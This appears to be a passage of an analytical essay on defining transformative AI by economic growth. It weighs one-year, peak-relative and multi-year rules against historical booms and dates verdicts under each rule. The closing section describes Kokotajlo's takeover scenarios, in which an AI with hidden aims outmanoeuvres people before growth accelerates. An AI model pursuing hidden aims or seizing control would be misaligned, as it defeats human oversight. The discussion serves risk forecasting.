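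Libya's recovery didn't last. Output per person fell by 20% in 2013 and kept falling until 2016, so growth from 2011 to 2016 averaged only 2% a year. A five-year average would have excluded Libya only because its recovery failed, and would have counted Kuwait, where the recovery succeeded. Testing average growth from a low point is therefore most misleading after a successful reconstruction.

### Wartime growth above the old peak

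The peak condition excludes all of these recoveries, but it doesn't exclude an expanding war economy. US real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. Output per person, calculated using the population figures in FRED's *Population*, grew by 16.6%, 17.6% and 15.4%. It had been above its 1929 level since 1939, so each of these increases was over the highest earlier year.

All three years would therefore have met the 15% threshold in the bet between MacAskill and Moll, at least on annual figures (the BEA's quarterly growth rates start only in 1947). An older version of the accounts, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items*, gives increases of 16.0%, 17.1% and 14.9%. On those figures, 1943 would have narrowly missed the threshold and been one of the bet's close calls.

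Some of this growth was still catch-up. If the economy had grown by 3% a year from 1929, output in 1940 would have been about 15% higher than it was. The surge in 1941 only brought output back to roughly that trend. The peak condition doesn't account for this, because it compares output with its earlier peak rather than with the trend. But growth in 1942 and 1943 took output far above the trend, so catch-up can't explain all of the growth.

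Most of the extra output went to the war. The Census Bureau table shows that real GDP per person rose by 56% between 1940 and 1943, while consumption per person rose by only 4%. In 1946, after the war, GDP per person fell by 12% but consumption rose by 11%, because factories had switched from making weapons to making goods for households.

The surge in output also faded. Output per person fell by 17% between 1944 and 1947 and didn't regain its 1944 level until 1955. From 1929 to 1955, which includes the Depression, the war and demobilization, output per person grew by an average of 2.5% a year.

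Requiring growth to last longer would have only narrowly excluded the wartime boom, even though the tests are meant to detect a new economic era and the boom involved just three years of total mobilization. Total output grew by an average of 14.0% a year between 1939 and 1944, just short of 15%, and reached 1.78 times its starting level within four years.

### Oil, accounting and the size of a country

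Guyana passes all of these tests by a wide margin, but its growth came from an offshore oil boom, not from a recovery or transformative AI. Its output grew by 43.5% in 2020, when most of the world was in recession, and by 20.1%, 63.3%, 33.8%, 43.8% and 19.3% in the years from 2021 to 2025. Output in 2025 was about six and a half times its 2019 level.

A test covering a longer period could have shown the difference. Davidson's ten-year rule already excludes the boom because growth fell to 20.1% in the boom's second year, and the IMF projects growth of only 1.1% in 2031.

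Kuwait's output grew by 17% in 2003, a year after it passed its 1972 peak. That growth would satisfy a 15% peak-relative rule, although the rule correctly excludes the much faster growth after the Gulf War.

Irish GDP can jump without a comparable change in what people in Ireland produce, because multinational companies book so much of their business there. The best-known case is 2015, when companies' transfers of intellectual property helped raise recorded GDP by about a quarter. GDP also grew 16.3% in 2021, according to the IMF. It had grown in 2020 too, so 2021 passes a 15% test with the peak condition.

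Ireland's economy grew 12.3% in 2025 if one compares total output in 2025 with total output in 2024, but only 3.0% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Anyone betting on Irish growth should decide in advance which measure counts.

World output is much harder to fool because one country's jump is only a small part of it. If a country produces a share s of world output and grows at a rate g, while everyone else grows by 3%, world growth is

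s × g + (1 − s) × 3%

Guyana produces roughly 0.02% of the world's output, so even its best year added only about a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, a country that produced a quarter of world output would have to grow by 111% to lift world growth to 30%, and a country that produced a tenth would have to grow by 273%.

Some national gains also cancel out in the world total. When a company moves its patents to Ireland, the gain there should come with a loss elsewhere, though statisticians may not record all of it. National slumps partly cancel out too. In 2020, Macao's output fell by 54% and Guyana's rose by 43.5%, but world output fell by less than 3%. National changes cancel out less when a shock hits many countries at once, as pandemics and world wars do.

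### Which rule fails where

The table shows how eight cases compare with a 15% threshold for one-year growth, peak-relative growth and the five-year average, and whether each doubled within four years. For recoveries, the five-year average and the doubling test start at the low point, because a question with no fixed dates would allow that starting point. For the other booms, they start in whichever year gives the highest result. Figures for Libya are per person, and the last two figures for Macao rely on IMF projections.

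| Case | One year of 15% growth | One year 15% above the earlier peak | Five-year average of 15% | Doubling within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World after the pandemic | No, 6.7% | No, 3.8% | No, 4.1% | No, 1.18 times |
| US recovery from 1933 | No, 12.9% | No, 5.1% | No, 6.7% | No, 1.43 times |
| Macao from 2022 | Yes, 75% | No, still below peak | Yes, 16% | Yes, 2.04 times |
| Kuwait from 1991 | Yes, 83% | No, still below peak | Yes, 23% | Yes, 2.69 times |
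| Libya from 2011 | Yes, 92% | No, still below peak | No, 2% | No, 1.92 times |
| US war economy, 1939–44 | Yes, 18.9% | Yes, 18.9% | No, 14.0% | No, 1.78 times |
| Guyana's oil boom | Yes, 63% | Yes, 63% | Yes, 40% | Yes, 3.77 times |
| Ireland around 2021 | Yes, 16.3% | Yes, 16.3% | No, 8.7% | No, 1.41 times |

If the aim is to detect transformative AI, every "yes" is a false positive. The plain one-year rule produces six, and the others produce three each, though not the same three. With the peak condition, the false positives are all booms that raised output to new highs. The average and the doubling rule, when used without that condition, count successful recoveries as booms, even though both rules require several years of growth.

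Combining the two kinds of protection works better than using either alone. If the five-year average or the doubling has to start from the earlier peak, Macao and Kuwait fail the test, and Guyana is the only remaining false positive. These cases were chosen to be difficult, so the counts don't show how often each rule would give the wrong result in practice.

Raising the threshold to 30% removes Ireland and the US war economy from the one-year tests. Macao, Kuwait and Libya still pass the plain one-year rule, because a rebound from a very deep slump can be as fast as any growth forecasters expect from AI. The peak condition excludes all three at either threshold.

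### Would it help to require that AI was the cause?

A clause requiring AI to be the cause would easily exclude growth from Guyana's oil and the Second World War. It would be much harder to apply in a year when AI was one of several things affecting growth, as it already is in the world economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes a war shock weighing on energy importers while "AI-driven demand" lifts countries that supply the technology industry.

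Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is probably the clearest example. Its output was 12.4% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and in April the IMF projected that it would fall by 0.8% over the next four quarters. If customers were buying chips to train and run AI, then AI did cause that burst in one sense. But most people expect transformative AI to do the work of engineers and builders, not just to increase chip sales. A clause that says only "due to AI" would count growth from either source.

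The clause could give two answers even if everyone agreed on the size of each cause. Suppose US output per person rises 16% above its earlier peak, and economists attribute 10 percentage points to AI, 4 to rearmament and 2 to ordinary growth. Without AI, the rise would have been only 6%, so AI was needed to pass a 15% test. But AI's own contribution of 10 points is below the threshold. Rearmament was also needed to pass, because the rise would have been 12% without it.

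In practice, the points would be harder to separate. A government preparing for war might use AI to design weapons and run the factories that make them. The war would then be the reason for the spending, but the factories would need AI to meet the orders.

Despite its title, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* doesn't require AI to cause the growth. If the United States mobilized as it did in the 1940s, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could win because of a war. Leaving out the requirement lets both sides avoid an argument about causes, and it probably adds little to Moll and Ho's risk of losing. In the BEA's figures since 1929, annual growth in output per person has reached 15% only three times, all during World War II, and it hasn't exceeded 7% since 1944.

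The balance is different for a question that counts growth in any country, because an oil discovery or an accounting change has many more chances to produce a false positive. Even then, exclusions that people can check would be easier to use. For example, a question could cover only large economies, or exclude any year in which military spending exceeded a fifth of output.

Requiring consumption per person to grow by 15% as well would have excluded the US war economy, because consumption grew by only 6% in 1941, the best year for consumption during the boom. But this requirement could also exclude an AI boom that put most of its early output into data centres, power stations and robot factories, because consumption might lag behind GDP for several years, much as it did in the war. A limit on military spending wouldn't have that problem.

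## Should a short burst count, and how late can the verdict come?

AI could cause a boom that takes output far above its old peak but ends after a few years. This would be a level effect, a one-time gain followed by ordinary growth. Whether a milestone should count such a boom depends on how large the gain is and what the milestone is for.

### Why growth could surge and then slow

Suppose companies learn to automate half of their tasks but can't automate the rest. Output rises quickly while they install the new systems, but growth falls back once every company has them. Growth would stay higher only if the automation kept producing further growth, for example because machines build more machines.

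Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how large the one-time gain could be. In their model, output depends on a wide range of tasks, with people and machines spread evenly across them. AI then makes some tasks almost free, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Output is multiplied by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply. The parameter ρ (rho) is a negative number that reflects how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others, and a more negative value means worse bottlenecks.

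If AI leaves a tenth of the tasks to people and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. At that value of ρ, production is like a job whose steps are done one after another. Removing nine-tenths of the steps makes the job ten times faster. Each remaining step then gets ten times as many people and machines, which makes it ten times faster too.

The table applies the formula to other cases and adds how long growth of 30% a year would take to deliver each gain.

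| Tasks AI can't do cheaply | Output multiplied by (ρ = −1) | Years at 30% | Output multiplied by (ρ = −2) | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 16 | 10.6 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 17.6 | 32 | 13.2 |

A hundredfold gain could keep growth at 30% for more than seventeen years. That would pass Davidson's ten-year rule, although economists would still call it a level effect. Requiring fast growth to last longer therefore excludes only the smaller level effects and can't separate level effects from growth effects.

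These estimated gains are probably too high, because the formula assumes that AI can do unlimited amounts of each automated task. If AI could add only nine times the existing effort on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with everything automated. The gain might also arrive slowly. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over fifty years is growth of less than 10% a year, well below a 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays are possible and consider this argument weaker than their other two.

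Some economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. One pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took two to four decades to have their full effect on productivity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, with most of the gain over by 2050, because most companies can rent it over the internet. Another thought AI would add most to growth while companies were adopting it, so if adoption finished in 2045, growth over the next five years would be much lower than if adoption were still under way. A third compared AI to the internet boom of the late 1990s, when productivity growth rose for a few years and then returned to its average.

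The survey team published these comments because they were well argued, so we can't tell how many economists share the view. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth to be slightly faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s, rather than to fade.

### What would make fast growth last

Economists who expect the gains to fade often assume that people will still be needed for part of the work. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which people are no longer needed. Today, investment can multiply machines but not workers, so the supply of workers limits growth. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear and growth would rise for as long as the economy could keep expanding.

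Natural resources would still slow growth somewhat. In one version of the model, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. Capital now earns about a third of income. If full automation raised its share to 95%, with the other 5% going to land and other resources, an economy that had grown by 2% a year would grow by about 27% a year. That thirteenfold acceleration would be permanent, yet it would never meet a 30% threshold, while a single year of 31% growth would.

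One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues put the upper limit on sustainable growth even lower, at around 20%, because of limits on consumption, natural resources and politics. If that is right, growth above 30% could only be a burst, and no AI boom could meet a rule requiring many years of it.

Automating research without automating production is more likely to cause a temporary surge. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so keeping technology improving at the same rate takes ever more research. Using one estimate of how quickly this happens, Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth. Automating research would raise that to a half. If the population grew by 1% a year, technological growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, a barely noticeable change.

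The years before the economy settled down could be very different. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could grow enormously for a while, until a shortage of people to build chips and do other physical work held it back.

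Such a surge might not end, though, because the extra research could lead to machines that automate production as well. A few fast years would then begin a permanent acceleration. Growth could also keep accelerating with only research automated, if each advance made further research productive enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Trammell and Korinek express this condition as a ratio that must exceed one. The ratio is about a third for the whole US economy, about five for semiconductors, and above one for software. The main disagreement is therefore over whether automated research would behave like research in general or like research on chips and software.

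Korinek and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* finds that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in its extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15%. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from automating existing cognitive work. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, so the 15% could be the peak of a burst or an early year of a longer period of fast growth. In the extreme scenario, US output in 2030 would be 32% higher than without AI. If growth then immediately returned to 2% a year, the economy would have gained about fourteen years of ordinary growth.

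Potlogea and Ho give a reason to expect more than one fast year. In simulations with Epoch AI's growth model, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated between 50% and 70%. Companies would still have many tasks left to automate at that point, which could keep the boom going. The model's timing is much less convincing. With its default settings, it projected 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

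During the first few years, GDP figures alone would not distinguish a burst from a lasting acceleration. The share of income going to workers might help. That share falls towards zero in most of the models with lasting fast growth that Trammell and Korinek review, whereas automating research alone probably leaves workers with a substantial share. A 30% boom in which wages kept pace with output would therefore look more like a temporary one. This test isn't reliable, because in at least one special case rapid growth lasts and workers' share stays constant.

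### Should the burst count?

The best argument for counting a short burst is that people keep the gains after growth slows. Average output per person is about $23,000 a year. If AI raised it a hundredfold over seventeen years, to $2.3 million, and growth then stopped, it would be very odd to say that AI had not transformed the world.

The case against counting growth as transformative is much stronger for a single year at 30%. People would notice, but they would only have the economy they had expected to have before the end of the next decade.

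The cases in between depend on how much output rises in total. Three years of 30% growth raise output as much as 27 years of 3% growth, and five years raise it as much as 44, about the length of a working life. A boom that gives people a working lifetime's growth in five years seems transformative even if no further growth follows. If so, the total gain matters more than whether growth stays high, and a rule that requires output to reach some multiple of its starting level is better than one that requires many consecutive fast years.

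Someone testing a theory of growth has good reason not to count a short burst. If the theory predicts that machines will keep multiplying and growth will stay high, five fast years followed by stagnation would be evidence against it, however rich people had become.

### The same boom under seven rules

Suppose world output grows by 3% a year through 2030 and then by just over 30% a year, enough to meet rules that require growth above 30%. The table gives the first year in which the boom would satisfy each rule. The last column gives the likely date when published figures would show this, since the IMF usually publishes detailed figures for a calendar year the following April.

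| Rule | First met | Output, with 2030 = 100 | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year 30% above the earlier peak | 2031 | 130 | April 2032 |
| Ten-year average above 6% | 2032 | 169 | April 2033 |
| Output doubles within four years | 2033 | 220 | April 2034 |
| Four times the output of 2024 | 2035 | 371 | April 2036 |
| Five-year average of 30% | 2035 | 371 | April 2036 |
| Eight years, each at 30% | 2038 | 816 | April 2039 |
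| More than ten years, each above 30% | 2041 | 1,792 | April 2042 |

The world economy is eight times as large as it was in 2030 by the time the eight-year rule is met, and eighteen times as large by the time Davidson's rule, in the last row, is met. People would notice growth that large without official statistics.

A test that averages growth over a longer window can be met sooner if its threshold is lower. The boom meets the ten-year test, which requires average growth of only 6%, in its second year. It doesn't meet the five-year test, which requires 30%, until 2035.

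The table also shows roughly how long the boom would have to last to count under each rule. If it ended after two years, it would meet only the first two rules. The fourth rule, from Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, is easier to meet because ordinary growth after the boom also counts toward it. If growth returned to 3% after 2034, output would still reach four times its 2024 level in 2040, four years before the bet's deadline.

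Using annual data can delay the verdict by another year. In the table, total output in 2031 is 30% higher than in 2030. But if the economy's annual growth rate jumped from 3% to 30% on January 1, 2031, total output for that year would be only 16% higher, because output would have started the year near its old level and risen gradually. Annual data would first show 30% growth for 2032, and the verdict under the one-year rule would come in April 2033.

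Quarterly data arrive sooner than annual data. If US output followed the same path, it would be about 19% higher in the third quarter of 2031 than a year earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, so MacAskill's side could win in October 2031 its bet on 15% growth. That is about a year and a half before a 30% rule based on annual world output would be met, although much of the difference comes from the bet's lower threshold.

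Revisions matter most for rules that require every year to meet the threshold. If one year's growth was first reported at 30.4% and later revised to 29.8%, the revision would break an eight-year run, perhaps after people had announced it was complete.

### Which year gets the date

Once a growth rule has been met, people still have to decide which year transformative AI arrived. Under the doubling rule, the boom in the table could be dated to 2029, 2031 or 2033. Output more than doubles between 2029 and 2033, so the four-year interval starts in 2029, although growth was still 3% in 2030. The first fast year is 2031, and the rule is first met in 2033. Under the ten-year average, the window that passes in 2032 starts in 2022, which would be an absurd date for the boom.

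Dating the milestone to the first fast year makes more sense for history. If growth stays at 30% from 2031 through 2038, we would normally say that the boom began in 2031. Hausmann and colleagues date growth accelerations to their start for the same reason. The disadvantage is that nobody knows the date at the time, which is also a problem with recessions. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

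Forecasting platforms usually date a boom by the year it meets the rule, because they can settle the question then. Davidson's ten-year rule instead uses the year the boom starts. A boom that began in 2099 would meet his 2100 deadline, but forecasters would not know until about 2110 whether it had lasted long enough.

The choice can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each year from 2031 to 2080 a 2% chance of being the start of an AI boom and thinks half of such booms would last at least eight years.

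| What has to happen by the end of 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A boom starts | 40% |
| A boom starts that goes on to last eight years | 20% |
| A boom completes its eighth year | 13% |

The forecaster has the same beliefs in every row. Requiring the boom to last halves the probability. Dating it to the end of its eighth year cuts the remaining probability by a third, because the boom then has to start by 2043. Two people who report 20% and 13% might therefore think they disagree about AI when they only disagree about which year to date the boom to.

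### If the decisive events come first

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, argues that economic growth is a poor guide to the events that matter most. He is mainly concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks that point may already have passed by the time growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay. To raise world output, companies have to build power stations and robots, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators, while an AI system trying to gain control would only have to overcome the people who could stop it. He doesn't claim that loss of control must come first, and he accepts that it could come years after growth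 takes off. He thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why the capabilities and the delays should match.

In one of his scenarios, new technology takes several years to spread through the economy, but an AI system with hidden aims needs much less time to defeat its opponents, so growth is still close to normal when people lose control. AI research then speeds up so much that growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.

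His other main scenario involves an AI system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to replace many workers, so it hardly affects GDP, but it is so good at science and at predicting people that it can outmanoeuvre them. Growth speeds up gradually afterwards, as the costs come down. Under Christiano's doubling test this would count as a slow takeoff, even though the decisive event came early and with little economic warning.

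Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up until around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At those speeds, the 150-year gap would shrink to 1.5 to 15 years. This is only one precedent, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

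After discussing the argument with him, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because he thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies. If Christiano is right, GDP would give some warning, but possibly not much.

Trammell and Korinek support part of Kokotajlo's case. They expect that if automated research sets off the acceleration, economic indicators will show very little sign of it beforehand, so normal growth today is not good evidence that a transformation is far away. Growth could even fall at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have argued that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can temporarily reduce output while companies pay to reorganize around them.

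A long duration rule makes the problem worse. Suppose the point of no return comes in 2029, two years before the boom in the table. Under the one-year rule, the verdict comes in April 2032, about three years too late. Under the eight-year rule, it comes in April 2039, about ten years too late. Since even the shorter rule provides no warning, a warning would have to come from something that changes earlier, such as what AI systems can do or how much of their own development they carry out.

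Defenders of growth milestones can reply that most of the rules were never meant to give early warning. A bet needs a result that both sides will accept, and people might not recognize a point of no return even after it had passed. Someone testing whether AI can permanently raise growth has to wait several years, because the theory is about what happens in those years. Taking eight years is no more a fault in an eight-year rule than in a study of whether a medical treatment's effects last eight years.

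This seems right for bets and for tests of growth theories, but people concerned about AI risk also use forecasts of transformative AI to judge how much time they have. A median date of 2038 could mean that a forecaster expects eight years of explosive growth to end then. A government that took 2038 as its deadline would still be preparing seven years after the boom began.
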